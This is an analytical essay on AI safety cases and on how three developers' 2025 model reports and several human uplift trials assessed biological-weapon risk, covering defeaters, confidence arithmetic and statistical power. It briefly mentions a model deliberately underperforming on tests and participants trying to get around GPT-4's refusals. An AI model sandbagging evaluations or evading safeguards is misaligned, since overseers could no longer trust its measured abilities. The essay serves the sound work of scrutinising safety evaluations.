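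Changing the name would have done little about confirmation bias, the habit of looking for evidence that supports what one already believes. An author whose task is to argue that a system is safe will tend to conclude that it is. The safety researcher Nancy Leveson has criticised safety cases on this ground, and *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) notes that her criticisms closely match Haddon-Cave's. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, who work on safety cases themselves, accept that the risk is real.

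One remedy is to make authors write down specific reasons why their claims might be false, or why the evidence might not support them. Safety engineers call these reasons defeaters. For example, the Nimrod safety case claimed that a suppression system would put out a fire in the compartment, and an obvious defeater is that the compartment may have no such system. Someone then has to investigate the doubt and, if it is unfounded, record why. If it is correct, the claim fails and the engineers must change the aircraft or the argument.

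In Assurance 2.0, a method that Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby set out in 2021, a safety case presents the positive argument, then the challenges to it, called defeaters, and then the remaining risks and doubts. Some defeaters always survive because the evidence that would settle them is too expensive to collect or doesn't exist. These become residual doubts, and the people writing the safety case have to explain why the system is acceptable despite them. The people who wrote the Nimrod safety case had a list of open hazards but never had to give that explanation.

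The quality of a list of doubts depends on who compiles it. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) recommends bringing in challengers from outside the developer who are assigned to find flaws. Since nobody can investigate every doubt at once, it also recommends ranking defeaters by how likely each is to be right, how much it would damage the argument and how much work it would take to resolve.

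None of this helps if the person who signs the document has not read it. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Bloomfield and five co-authors therefore propose that whoever approves a deployment should also write a short statement of what they can explain and predict about the system, what they do not understand, and whether that matters. They devised tests for checking such statements but have not yet tried them on anyone. Even so, if a QinetiQ manager had been required to state in writing that they had not read the reports, they might have read them.

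### Six claims at 95%

Defeaters show where the doubts are but don't measure the total doubt, so some safety engineers attach a probability to each claim and combine the probabilities.

Suppose a developer argues that its model can't help anyone carry out a serious cyberattack, and that the argument needs six claims to be true. The test tasks resembled real attacks, the testers brought out the model's full ability, the model was not underperforming on purpose, and so on. The developer is 95% confident of each. Any one of them looks solid. If they are independent, so that learning that one is false says nothing about the rest, the chance that all six hold is

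0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.95⁶ ≈ 0.74

About one time in four, the argument rests on something false.

The six claims may well not be independent. Each has a 5% chance of being false. In the worst case, no two are ever false at once, so the chances of failure add up to 6 × 5% = 30%, and the chance that all six are true is 70%. In the best case, the claims are either all true or all false, because they depend on the same thing, and the chance that all six are true is 95%. Without any assumption about how the claims are related, that chance can be anywhere from 70% to 95%.

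Tests of a single model usually share staff, software and assumptions, so the probability that all six claims are true may often be higher than 74%. But the same overlap is a reason to recheck the 95% assigned to each claim. If one faulty tool could undermine all six claims, the developer needs to be sure about the tool, and 95% may have been too high for each.

The result is also the probability that the argument holds, not the probability that the system is safe. If the six claims together guarantee safety, the system is at least that likely to be safe, because it may be safe for other reasons even when a claim is false. If the argument has a gap, the calculation doesn't account for it. For example, a Nimrod engineer could have assigned a probability to every claim in the safety case and still missed the overflowing fuel.

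A developer can raise the figure by adding a second line of argument, for example that safeguards would stop an attack even if the model could help with it. Two independent arguments that each hold with probability 74% would both fail about 7% of the time, so at least one would hold about 93% of the time. In this case, dependence between the arguments lowers the probability. If the same mistake undermines both, the second may add nothing, and the probability stays at 74%.

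### Confidence estimates for AI safety cases

Barrett and colleagues applied this kind of calculation to a published template for arguing that an AI model poses no unacceptable cyber risk because it lacks the ability. They found that, for a small fragment of the argument with seven components, a developer would have to be 99.3% sure of each component to be 95% sure of the whole fragment.

The paper uses two methods, which correspond to two of the cases above. The "product" method multiplies the probabilities, as if the claims were independent. The "sum of doubts" method adds up the chances of failure, which gives the worst case. At such high levels of confidence, the two almost agree. Seven doubts of 0.7% add up to 4.9%, while the product method gives a total doubt of about 4.8%. Both methods assume that every component is necessary, and the paper notes that a structure with several separate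 arguments for one claim might do better. But a complete safety case has far more than seven components.

It's hard to see how a developer could be 99.3% sure that, for instance, no user will find a better way of prompting the model next year, and the authors doubt it too. They suggest that a developer could more confidently make a weaker claim, such as that the probability of harm above a certain cost is no more than some stated percentage. They use an analogy with a weather forecaster to distinguish that percentage from confidence in the argument. If the forecaster predicts sun for tomorrow, and such forecasts have been right 19 times out of 20, the 95% describes how far to trust the forecaster.

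AI evaluators have no such record for catastrophic harm, so the figures have to come from judgement. The usual way to collect expert judgement is the Delphi method, in which panel members give estimates separately, see a summary of the others' views, and revise their own. Barrett and colleagues propose a panel made up entirely of language models, because an outsider can rerun the procedure, which is difficult with human experts, and because the models' reasoning may be easier to inspect. They describe the approach as worth investigating.

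A repeatable estimate can still be inaccurate, though. Language models learn from much of the same text and may make the same errors, so a panel of them could agree closely on a wrong estimate. The independence problem from the six-claim example would then also affect the estimate of each of the six probabilities. A model panel may be more useful for suggesting doubts that the developer had not considered, because people can check each doubt on its merits.

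### False precision

Many engineers would object to this kind of calculation because nobody has measured the 95% in "95% confident that the testers brought out the model's full ability". Multiplying six such guesses gives an answer to two digits, which a reader may mistake for a measurement. For example, the Nimrod safety case's one-in-a-million figure for fuel leaks looked like the product of careful analysis but was far too optimistic.

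Barrett and colleagues concede much of this. They found it very difficult to get credible numbers, but they argue that trying to produce them improves the safety case. An engineer who has to choose between 95% and 99% must ask what could go wrong, and can then calculate which doubt matters most.

The Nimrod case also shows that a number is easier to refute than a word. "Improbable" and "Tolerable" were no more accurate than the figure of one in a million. But anyone with the maintenance records could have shown that the figure was wrong, whereas it is much harder to show that a fuel leak isn't "improbable" until somebody defines the word.

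This reply works for fuel leaks, which happen often enough to count. It works less well for a first-of-its-kind AI catastrophe, which has no maintenance log. For such cases, a range stated with its assumptions is more defensible than a single figure. "Between 70% and 95%, depending on whether these six claims could fail together" is clumsy, but a decision-maker can see from it what to ask about next. A reader given only "74%" can't see that it assumes the claims are independent, and a reader given only "very likely" can't see the arithmetic either.

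Engineers also disagree about how to show confidence to executives. Barrett and colleagues prefer pictures to text, since executives may have little technical background. Tim Kelly, a safety-case specialist at the University of York whose warnings Haddon-Cave endorsed, thought that complex coloured diagrams dazzle people and make both authors and readers overconfident. He gave the example of a box claiming that all identified hazards "have been acceptably mitigated", with a pointer to a hazard log where the real position is messier. A picture that showed open hazards as prominently as closed ones might satisfy both sides, and could have helped the Nimrod customers, who were briefed with slides.

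### What AI safety cases have not borrowed

AI researchers often justify safety cases by pointing to their long use in aviation and nuclear power. Feakins and colleagues reply that this justification holds only if AI developers also adopt those industries' methods, and that so far developers have mostly taken the name and the general idea.

Their main complaint is that AI researchers mostly leave the safety argument until a model is finished. The Nimrod's safety case also came late, about 30 years after the aircraft. A case written that late tends to become what Kelly called an "apologetic safety case". A redesign has become too expensive, so its writers make the best argument they can from whatever evidence is available. An AI developer that finds a serious hazard in a finished model is under similar pressure, although it can at least retrain the model or delay the release.

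Feakins and colleagues also find mistakes in how AI researchers build the arguments. In the cyber template that Barrett and colleagues used, the claim that the system "poses no risk of novel cyberattacks" rests on evidence with no argument for why the evidence supports it. Test results cannot establish a claim that broad by themselves. A probability attached to the results would measure only confidence in the tests, but most of the doubt is about whether the results support the claim.

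Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, worries that writing safety cases harms how people think, and would rather have developers concentrate on gathering evidence. Feakins and colleagues think he is describing badly done safety cases. In their view, a proper safety case is mainly a way to collect evidence about risk throughout development. They use safety engineers' term "paper safety" for a case that merely confirms a decision. They do not accuse AI researchers of aiming for paper safety, and they credit them with rigorous testing.

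The history of older industries supports Greenblatt's worry more than this answer suggests. Britain's military had regulations, a contractor with decades of experience and a paid independent adviser, and still produced paper safety. Haddon-Cave pointed out that Lord Cullen's inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash had already heard many of the same complaints about railway safety cases. One former inspector of railways told Cullen that auditors followed paper trails and seldom asked whether the safety case itself was adequate. AI developers who copied the older industries would also copy this problem, unless they gave somebody the time and authority to challenge the safety argument.

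Feakins and colleagues also object to a suggestion in the AI literature that arguments about a developer's organisation and training culture matter only for less capable systems. They think such arguments should matter more as systems become more powerful, and the Nimrod case supports this view. While BAE Systems was preparing its reports, the part of the ministry responsible for supporting the aircraft was trying to cut its costs by 20% in five years. A former senior RAF officer told the review that people had once needed to be on top of airworthiness to get ahead, but that by 2004 they needed to be on top of their budgets.

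## Biological-weapons claims in three model reports of spring 2025

The Nimrod engineers at least had a document that listed hazards one by one. AI developers usually publish a looser document with tests, scores and a conclusion. In spring 2025, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic published such reports within about ten weeks of each other. All three companies had to answer much the same question, which was whether the new model could seriously help someone without specialist training make a biological weapon.

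The three companies' thresholds have different names but describe similar risks. OpenAI's "High" level applies to a model that could meaningfully help novices create known biological threats. Google DeepMind's "critical capability level" concerns significant help to a "low-resourced actor" who wants to cause mass casualties. Anthropic's "AI Safety Level 3", or ASL-3, concerns help to people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree. The evidence was also broadly similar, since each company's model beat human specialists on some written tests. Yet OpenAI concluded that its model fell just short of the threshold, Google DeepMind concluded that its model had not reached the threshold, and Anthropic concluded that it could not tell whether its model had.

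### OpenAI's o3

OpenAI's *o3 and o4 mini system card*, published in April, reported that o3 did not reach the High level. But it also said that several biology tests indicated the company's models were "on the cusp of being able to meaningfully help novices", and that OpenAI expected models to reach that level in the near future. OpenAI had already used the "on the cusp" sentence in the card for an earlier product, deep research.

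OpenAI reported four biology tests. It ran some of them on a "helpful-only" version of o3, which it had trained not to refuse dangerous requests.

| Test | o3's result | Human comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Long written answers on five stages of making a weapon | Above 20% at every stage (helpful-only version) | None given |
| Virology troubleshooting, multiple choice | Above the human average | 40% on average |
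| Fixing errors in laboratory protocols, short answers | Below the experts' median, except for one version | Median 42%, consensus 54% (19 scientists with PhDs) |
| Hard-to-find practical knowledge, multiple choice | Between the two expert figures | 63% at the 80th percentile of PhDs, consensus 80% |

These results are mixed. No model except a helpful-only o3 with internet access beat the median scientist at fixing protocols. All the models beat the human average in virology, but so did GPT-4o, a much older model that OpenAI was not calling dangerous. OpenAI did not explain how the four results support the phrase "on the cusp", or what scores would have put o3 over the threshold.

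OpenAI warned in the card that its confidence intervals could be too narrow, because they reflect how much a model varies on the same questions but not how much the choice of questions matters. It also described its results as a lower bound, since better prompting or further training might bring out more ability. This second warning makes the card's conclusion less certain, because if the measured ability is just under a threshold, the true ability may well be over it.

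OpenAI also gave government institutes in the United States and Britain early access to test o3's biological capabilities. It summarised what METR, Apollo Research and a cybersecurity firm found in other areas, but reported no biological findings from either institute.

### Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google DeepMind said it answered "no" because Gemini 2.5 Pro "does not yet consistently or completely enable progress through key bottleneck stages", the steps where an attempt to build a weapon is most likely to fail.

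In its own testing, the company ran six sets of multiple-choice questions on biology and chemistry, and experts judged the model's answers to open-ended questions. The company explained that the multiple-choice questions cover knowledge that is necessary but not sufficient for causing severe harm. On that reasoning, a low score is evidence of safety, but a high score doesn't show whether the model is dangerous.

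Gemini's scores were high, but a reader of the report could not easily tell because Google DeepMind compared the scores only with those of earlier Gemini models. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) added human experts' scores in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* Gemini did better than the experts on three of the six question sets and was plausibly level with them on the rest. The comparison is unfair to the experts on the virology questions because they answered a harder version.

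The multiple-choice tests could no longer rule anything out, so the conclusion depended on how experts judged the open-ended answers. Google DeepMind published no scores for those answers, but acknowledged that some were "technically precise and potentially actionable". An outside team acting as attackers found the model's steps too broad to be much use, but the team had tested an earlier version of the model.

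The words "consistently or completely" also set a stricter standard than the threshold does. A model that helped with four bottlenecks out of five, or with all five in only half of its attempts, would not enable progress both consistently and completely. It might still "significantly assist" someone, which is all the critical capability level requires.

Google DeepMind's summary then stated the claim more firmly, concluding that because the model reached no critical capability level (CCL), it is "therefore unlikely to pose significant risk of severe harm". The summary also leaves out doubts about whether Gemini could greatly accelerate AI research. Its table lists "CCL not reached", while the detailed discussion in the same document answers "Likely no" and acknowledges that the company had no dedicated test.

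### Anthropic's uplift trial

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and the less capable Claude Sonnet 4 in May. Of the three reports, only Anthropic's included evidence from a trial of uplift with human participants.

According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2025), participants from two outside firms had up to two days to write a detailed plan for acquiring a biological weapon. They worked in groups of 8 to 10. The control group had only basic internet resources, while the others also had a Claude model with its safeguards removed. Nobody handled any biological material. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans against a list of the key steps.

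| Group | Average score | Multiple of the control group |
|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 25% ± 13 | 1 |
| Internet and Claude Sonnet 4 | 42% ± 11 | 1.70 |
| Internet and Claude Opus 4 | 63% ± 13 | 2.53 |

Every participant made at least one critical mistake, with or without Claude.

Anthropic judged these multiples against two thresholds. An uplift of 2.8 times or less would keep the risk acceptable, and an uplift of 5 times or more (or a "raw uplift" of at least 0.8) would create significant additional risk. Anthropic attributed both figures to an unpublished "threat analysis", but gave a reason for thinking them cautious. Carrying out a plan is much harder than writing one, because a real attacker also needs materials, persistence and skills that are hard to learn from text. A given uplift on paper should therefore mean less uplift in reality. Anthropic kept a similar threshold for the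 paper exercise, although this difference might have justified a more lenient one.

In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, written for the research group Epoch AI, Ho and Berg (2025) point out that the upper threshold of five times the control group's 25% is 125%. No model could reach that if plans are marked out of 100%. The alternative threshold of 0.8 has the same problem if it means a gain of 80 percentage points, since that would take a score of 105%. A model could reach it if it means a score of 80%, but Anthropic did not define the scale.

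The lower threshold works out to a score of 70%, so Opus 4's 63% was within the range Anthropic had called acceptable. Anthropic still decided the result was "sufficiently close" that it could not rule out ASL-3.

The arithmetic supports that decision. If the ±13 points describe uncertainty about the control group's average, that average could be as low as 12% or as high as 38%, and a score of 63% would be an uplift of 1.7 to 5.3 times, a range that includes both thresholds. If they instead describe how much individual participants differed, the typical error in the average of nine people is about 13/√9 ≈ 4.3 points, and the uplift ranges from about 2.1 to 3.0 times. Both ranges include 2.8, so a trial this small could not have shown whether Opus 4 was above or below that threshold.

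### From "cannot rule out" to stronger safeguards

The rest of Anthropic's evidence on Opus 4 was mixed. On long virology tasks, which involved designing a workflow and writing laboratory protocols, the company treated a score below 50% as ruling out ASL-3 and one above 80% as suggesting it. Opus 4 scored 83% on one task and 72% on the other. Deloitte's biosecurity staff, who spent three days questioning the models, reported substantially increased risk at some stages of acquiring a weapon. But Opus 4 outperformed experts on only 17 of 33 questions about biological weapons, below both the threshold of 27 and an earlier Claude model's 18. Anthropic added that human grading made this test unreliable.

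Anthropic's policy at the time put the burden on the company to show that an ability was absent, so when the evidence was mixed, "cannot rule out" was enough to trigger the ASL-3 safeguards, which included tighter security and automatic filters. In September, Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) explained that the filters check users' requests and the model's answers in real time and block a narrow class of harmful information.

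Anthropic never established that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold, so if its rule had required that proof, it would have released the model under the older safeguards. The company called its decision to use stronger safeguards "precautionary" and "provisional". It also noted that tests that can show a model *has* crossed a threshold are much harder to run than tests that can show it hasn't, typically because they need trials with people. Requiring positive proof could therefore have delayed the stronger safeguards for a long time.

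### Ruling out the next level

In the same card, Anthropic concludes that it could "confidently rule out" the next level, ASL-4. The two conclusions are consistent because the levels concern different people. ASL-4 concerns substantial help to a state weapons programme with moderate resources, for example by designing a new weapon. Such a programme already employs people who can follow a protocol and work out why it failed, so a model that greatly helps a novice might not help the programme at all.

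So Anthropic could consistently leave one level open and close the other. Whether it had the evidence to do so *confidently* is another matter. It had three kinds:

- On "creative biology" questions about modifying harmless organisms, Opus 4 averaged 0.45 and the older Claude Sonnet 3.7 averaged 0.41. Anthropic called this weak evidence. The firm that wrote the questions expected human experts to score about 10%.
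- On six computational biology tasks, all the models fell clearly below the rule-out bar on four. Many answers on the other two were above it. Anthropic found that models could sometimes get high scores on these tasks by looking up published results.
- One outside expert questioned the models for two days and thought Opus 4 unlikely to help specialists to a worrying degree. He or she found it about as capable as a version of Sonnet 3.7, which Anthropic considered far from the threshold.

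Much of this evidence shows only that the new model resembled the old one. Anthropic warned that the creative biology questions were open to a "frog-boiling effect", in which a series of small steps hides the crossing of a threshold, so it did not treat them as a strong rule-out. The same warning applies to the expert's finding. Anthropic also called its account of the ASL-4 threat preliminary. Opus 4 may well have been far from ASL-4, but "we think it very unlikely" would have fitted the evidence better than "confidently".

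### The claim about Claude Sonnet 4

Anthropic's boldest biological claim got less attention. It decided that Sonnet 4 was below the ASL-3 threshold and released it with the ordinary safeguards.

On the long virology tasks, Sonnet 4 scored 55% and 63.5%. Both scores are above 50%, the line below which Anthropic would have ruled the ability out, and both are in the range where its own rules called for further evaluation. The model card says of these scores that Sonnet 4 "remains below our rule-in threshold", which is true but means only that Anthropic had not shown the ability to be present. The company used a different standard for Opus 4, asking whether it could show that the ability was absent.

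Anthropic also had other evidence. Deloitte found Sonnet 4 similar to Sonnet 3.7 and clearly weaker than Opus 4, and the uplift of 1.70 times was well under 2.8. But the participants in the trial had used an earlier version of Sonnet 4, which Anthropic thought was probably less capable than the one it released. The company planned more testing and expected, perhaps correctly, that the results would not change its conclusion. A reader who saw only that Sonnet 4 "remained below the thresholds of concern" would not have known that the trial used an earlier version or that more testing was planned.

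### Stein-Perlman's criticism

In June 2025 Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs a website that tracks AI companies' safety practices, published *AI companies’ eval reports mostly don’t support their claims*. He had read OpenAI's and Anthropic's cards and an earlier Google DeepMind report containing the same "consistently or completely" sentence. His main complaint was that none of the companies explained how it got from scores to conclusions. OpenAI never said what results would change its mind. Google DeepMind didn't make clear whether it thought Gemini was weaker than a human expert, or safe even if stronger. Anthropic repeatedly noted that Sonnet 4 was less capable than Opus 4, which doesn't mean that Sonnet 4 lacked dangerous abilities. He also called Anthropic's thresholds for the uplift trial and the 33 questions "absurd".

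The reports support most of this, but he overstated one point. He wrote that o3 matched or substantially outperformed experts on every biology test after the first, but most versions of o3 did worse than the median scientist at fixing protocols. His more careful conclusion, that OpenAI's results did not rule out dangerous abilities, still holds.

He also argued that companies test their models badly and so underestimate them, and gave some examples that he described as cherry-picked:

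- Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on its only test of AI research ability. It later let the model make several attempts, and the score became about 0.72.
- On part of the same kind of test, Anthropic got a score of 0.21 from an older Claude model. METR had got 0.51 from that model. Anthropic's next model scored 0.24, so the tester made a much bigger difference than the upgrade.
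- Meta gave models very little help on a set of hacking tests. When other researchers repeated the tests with better tools, one score rose from 5% to 100%.

In the Meta example, Meta wrote the tests, but MediaPost's *Google Software Engineers Can Take A Nap While Software Solves Problems* gives the original 0.05 as the score of GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model. Glazunov and Brand (2024), two security researchers at Google, studied whether language models could look for software flaws as a human expert does. They let the model run scripts and watch a program's behaviour in a debugger. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google's Naptime Framework to Boost Vulnerability Research with AI*, the perfect score came on tests of one common type of flaw, the buffer overflow. On a harder type, the score rose from 0.24 to 0.76. Stein-Perlman argued that Meta was not justified in inferring safety from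 the low scores, though he did not think the model was dangerous.

Allowing several attempts is fair when a user can tell which one worked. For example, someone trying to speed up a program can time each version. Anthropic argued that biology is different because an attacker would have no way of knowing which answer was best. It therefore relied on Opus 4's average score on creative biology questions, 0.45, rather than the 0.81 that came from taking the best of 30 answers to each question. It published both figures, so readers who disagree can use the higher one.

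All of Stein-Perlman's elicitation examples come from programming, where tools and repeated attempts help a great deal. They show that a company can miss most of a model's ability, but not how much these three companies missed in biology.

In a comment under the essay, he said he did not expect test results to affect companies' safeguards much in practice, although Anthropic had just provided a counterexample with Opus 4.

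### Scoring the reports

In October, Reed and his two co-authors scored the same three reports against STREAM, a checklist of what developers should disclose about each chemical or biological test. On their best-documented tests, Anthropic's report at least partly met 11 of 23 criteria, OpenAI's met 11 of 20, and Google DeepMind's met 5 of 19. Between them, the three reports at least partly met 16 of 23 criteria, so each developer could have improved its report considerably by copying the others.

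No report fully described its elicitation or included a sample question. None stated what evidence would have led the company to a different conclusion, a complaint Stein-Perlman also made. Anthropic came closest by giving a threshold for most tests, but it did not say how it combined the results. If a model passes three thresholds and fails four, a reader cannot tell what Anthropic would decide.

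Reed and colleagues also found that the format of a test could hide progress. On OpenAI's version of the virology test, where the model picks a single answer, o3 and the older o1 both scored 59%. When the test's designers later ran a harder version, in which the model has to find every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. Anthropic had used the harder format, on which human experts average 22.1%.

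The main limit of the scores is that STREAM measures disclosure, so a company could score well by fully describing a poor test. All three scorers had also helped to write STREAM, and the companies published their reports before it existed. STREAM leaves out expert questioning and trials with people, which were the most informative parts of Anthropic's evidence.

### What the developers can say in reply

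Google DeepMind can point to a safety margin, because it sets internal alarm levels well below each critical level, so that a model which triggers no alarm is unlikely to reach the critical level before the next round of tests. That spring, Gemini's hacking ability set off an alarm, and the company responded by testing it more often. But Google DeepMind did not publish the alarm level for biology, so outsiders can't judge how wide that margin was. The method also depends on abilities growing fairly smoothly between tests.

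Anthropic allowed for error by giving its decision-makers the best score from any version of the model it tested during training, not just the final version's scores. OpenAI added safeguards to o3 even though its framework did not require them, which reduced the harm that could result from a mistaken "not High" rating.

The need for secrecy is a reasonable defence of some of the gaps. A detailed marking scheme for plans to acquire a biological weapon would help someone write such a plan. Anthropic said that it withheld some thresholds and results for this reason and gave the complete assessment to outside partners. Ho and Berg accept that the tradeoffs are hard, but they doubt that secrecy explains all the gaps. Disclosing whether a score can exceed 100%, for example, would not help a terrorist.

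They also consider Anthropic's precaution with Opus 4 largely justified. They argue that existing tests gave no strong evidence that language models could enable amateurs to make biological weapons, but largely because the tests revealed so little. In September, Anthropic disclosed that the size of the risk was "a source of healthy debate" among its staff, and it mentioned a 2024 laboratory pilot with eight participants that had found no uplift.

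These three companies attracted criticism partly because they had published reports that others could examine, so it would be unfair to conclude that they were the worst offenders. Ho and Berg looked at eight developers and found no information on whether xAI, Mistral, Alibaba or DeepSeek had tested for biological risks.

### From "on the cusp" to precaution

OpenAI changed its position quickly. In mid-June, its executives expected forthcoming models to reach the High level, according to Axios' *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent* (2025). In July the company released ChatGPT Agent, which can browse the web and carry out tasks for a user, and treated it as High in biology. It said it lacked "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, but was taking a precautionary approach.

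In April, OpenAI predicted that a model would cross the threshold. Three months later, it announced that it would act as though one had, which doesn't quite confirm the prediction. By then, two of the three developers had made precautionary classifications, and neither had said how likely it thought its model was to have the ability.

Anthropic has since moved towards graded phrases, such as "very unlikely" in its August 2026 Risk Report. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro FSF report*, from November 2025, is still built around critical capability levels.

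## Trials of AI help in biology with non-significant results

Uplift trials with human participants tend to be small, and small trials often find "no statistically significant difference". Many readers take this to mean that the model didn't help.

Researchers usually call a difference significant if chance alone would produce one at least that large less than 5% of the time. A non-significant difference may be due to chance, or it may be real but the trial too small to show it. Statistical power is the probability that a trial will detect an effect of a given size if the effect exists. When power is low, a trial will probably find no significant difference whether or not the model helps, so a non-significant result is only weak evidence that the model doesn't help.

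### OpenAI's GPT-4 study

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (January 2024) described a study with 100 participants. Fifty were biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience, and 50 were students who had taken at least one university biology course. OpenAI randomly chose half of the biologists and half of the students to use GPT-4 as well as the internet, making four groups of 25. The biologists with GPT-4 had a research version that answered dangerous questions, while the students with GPT-4 had the ordinary version and spent some of their time trying to get around its refusals.

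Participants had up to five hours for five written research tasks, one for each stage of creating a biological threat. Graders scored each answer out of 10 for accuracy, completeness and innovation, without knowing whether the participant had access to GPT-4. OpenAI also recorded how long each task took and how difficult participants found it.

Experts with GPT-4 scored 0.88 points higher on accuracy than experts without it, and the difference for students was 0.25 points. The differences in completeness scores were 0.82 points for experts and 0.41 for students. The other three measures showed no clear pattern.

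None of these differences was significant by OpenAI's chosen standard, a 5% threshold with a Bonferroni correction. The correction divides the threshold by the number of comparisons, so ten comparisons would lower it to 0.5%. OpenAI did not report its corrected threshold. The correction guards against false positives. Even with a useless model, 50 comparisons at the 5% level would produce two or three "significant" results by chance, on average.

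This lowers statistical power, which was already limited in this study. OpenAI acknowledged that with 100 participants it could detect "only very large effect sizes". It added in a footnote that the difference in accuracy would have been significant if it had tested total accuracy alone. It also warned that when the aim is to detect danger, missing a real effect may be much worse than a false alarm.

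Yet OpenAI's main conclusion was that GPT-4 provides "at most a mild uplift" in accuracy. OpenAI said in the next sentence that the uplift was not large enough to be conclusive, but "at most" presents an estimate as an upper limit. The true effect could as easily have been larger than the estimated 0.88 points as smaller, and a study that can detect only very large effects can't show that an effect is at most mild. "Mild" is also hard to interpret because OpenAI said it did not know how much extra access to information would be dangerous.

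### Objections to the correction

Gary Marcus, a professor emeritus at New York University, argued that OpenAI should not have used the Bonferroni correction. He said it is meant for researchers who try many comparisons without a clear hypothesis, whereas OpenAI had an obvious hypothesis from the start, that GPT-4 makes people more accurate, and could have tested it once. Walsh (2024), in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, called this the core objection to the study and said that the results would have been significant without the correction. In its footnote, OpenAI says this only about total accuracy.

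Marcus was right on the main question. OpenAI intended the study as a "tripwire", so a correction that reduces false alarms but makes missed dangers more common was a poor choice.

Marcus then made overconfident claims of his own. On one task, 4 of 25 experts with GPT-4 scored at least 8 out of 10, compared with 1 of 25 without it, and he suggested this meant experts with GPT-4 were "four times more likely to succeed". But if GPT-4 made no difference and the same five experts would have reached that score anyway, random assignment would still put at least four of them in the GPT-4 group about 17% of the time. He also pointed out that on each of the five tasks, more experts reached 8 with GPT-4 than without it, and compared this to five coin flips all landing heads, a 1-in-32 chance. The same experts did all five tasks, though, so if the GPT-4 group happened to contain better researchers,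 it would tend to lead on every one.

News reports mostly made the results sound more reassuring than they were. Bloomberg, as quoted by Marcus, wrote that GPT-4 poses "at most" a slight risk of helping people create biological threats, although the study had measured the accuracy of written answers. The newsletter item *GPT-4 Biothreat Risk is Low* went further. Its text called GPT-4 "barely more helpful than the web", but its subheading called it "no more risky than online search", which left out even the mild uplift.

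### A trial in a real laboratory

In the summer of 2025, the research nonprofit Active Site had novices work in a laboratory for eight weeks, whereas OpenAI's participants only wrote down what they would do. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. The study randomly assigned 76 people to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet and AI models. Most were undergraduates with very little laboratory experience.

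The AI group could use several models, including Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3, without the filters that block dangerous requests. The developers of these three models had each reached a different conclusion about novices that spring, so the trial addressed a question that the written tests had left open.

Participants attempted five harmless tasks that stand in for the skills needed to build a virus. The preregistered main outcome was whether a participant completed all three core tasks. Assessors did not know which group a sample came from.

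| Task | With AI | Internet only | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Micropipetting | 82% | 78% | 1.05 (0.89–1.25) |
| Cell culture (core) | 69% | 55% | 1.25 (0.97–1.62) |
| Molecular cloning (core) | 16% | 18% | 0.85 (0.42–1.69) |
| Virus production (core) | 18% | 12% | 1.54 (0.72–3.29) |
| RNA quantification | 10% | 7% | 1.58 (0.57–4.43) |
| **All three core tasks** | **5.2%** | **6.6%** | **0.79 (0.24–2.62)** |

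Four people with AI and five without it completed the core tasks. The P value was 0.759, meaning that if AI made no difference, chance would produce a result at least this favourable to AI about 76% of the time. The P value is not the probability that AI made no difference.

None of the separate tasks showed a significant difference either, although cell culture came close (P = 0.059). Among the 128 participants who attended nearly every session, the cell culture result was significant, with success rates of 80% and 62.5% (P = 0.025). Hong and colleagues did not correct for testing several secondary outcomes. If they had applied OpenAI's method to the four they registered, the threshold would have been 0.0125 and this result would not have been significant. They reasoned that each task reflects a distinct skill and that a correction would be too conservative.

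The researchers also split four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps, and found that a larger share of the AI group than of the other group completed 21 of them. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because someone who reaches the fifth step has usually passed the previous four, so a few persistent people can put their group ahead on a series of steps.

After seeing the results, the researchers fitted a Bayesian model that pooled all five tasks and allowed for differences in skill between participants. It estimated that AI multiplies success on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62, and gave an 85.5% probability that AI helps. For the three core tasks together, the estimate was 1.32 (0.69 to 2.35). The raw ratio for those three tasks was 0.79, so pooling reversed the direction of the main result. The model assumes that success on one task helps predict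 success on the others. This is reasonable because the tasks need overlapping skills, but the positive estimate for the core tasks depends on it.

### What sizes of effect remain possible

The interval for the main result runs from 0.24 to 2.62, which is consistent with AI cutting the number of novices who succeed by about three-quarters or multiplying it by more than two and a half. In percentage points, the range is from a 9.9-point drop in the success rate to a 6.9-point rise.

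These two ranges can lead readers to opposite conclusions. The researchers had planned the trial around an increase from 18.8% to 40.4%, a gain of 21.6 points and slightly more than a doubling. The trial is strong evidence against a 21.6-point gain, but it does not rule out a doubling. If the true success rates were 4% without AI and 10% with it, for example, AI would have raised success by only six points but multiplied it by 2.5, and both figures are within the trial's intervals. The multiple matters to someone worried about how many people could build a virus, because 2.5 times as many would succeed.

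Hong and colleagues' trial had limited power to detect an effect, largely because success rates were low. They calculated afterwards that if AI had doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, the trial would have had about a 36% chance of detecting the effect. If AI had tripled the odds, the chance would have been about three in four.

The interval includes both a large benefit and a large harm because nine successes are too few to exclude either. These results therefore don't show that AI doubled anything. If two more people in the AI group had succeeded, that group would have been ahead.

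### How people reported the result

The paper's summary concludes that AI models "did not substantially increase" novices' completion of complex procedures but "were associated with a modest performance benefit". Both claims are a little too firm. The main result alone can't exclude a substantial increase, and the evidence for a benefit is mostly non-significant or comes from analyses the researchers chose later. Elsewhere, the paper more carefully explains that the low completion rates limit what the main result can show. But it also states that AI "did improve cell culture performance", although the difference among all 153 participants narrowly missed significance. The claim has some support, since the AI group succeeded about six days earlier on average (P = 0.02).

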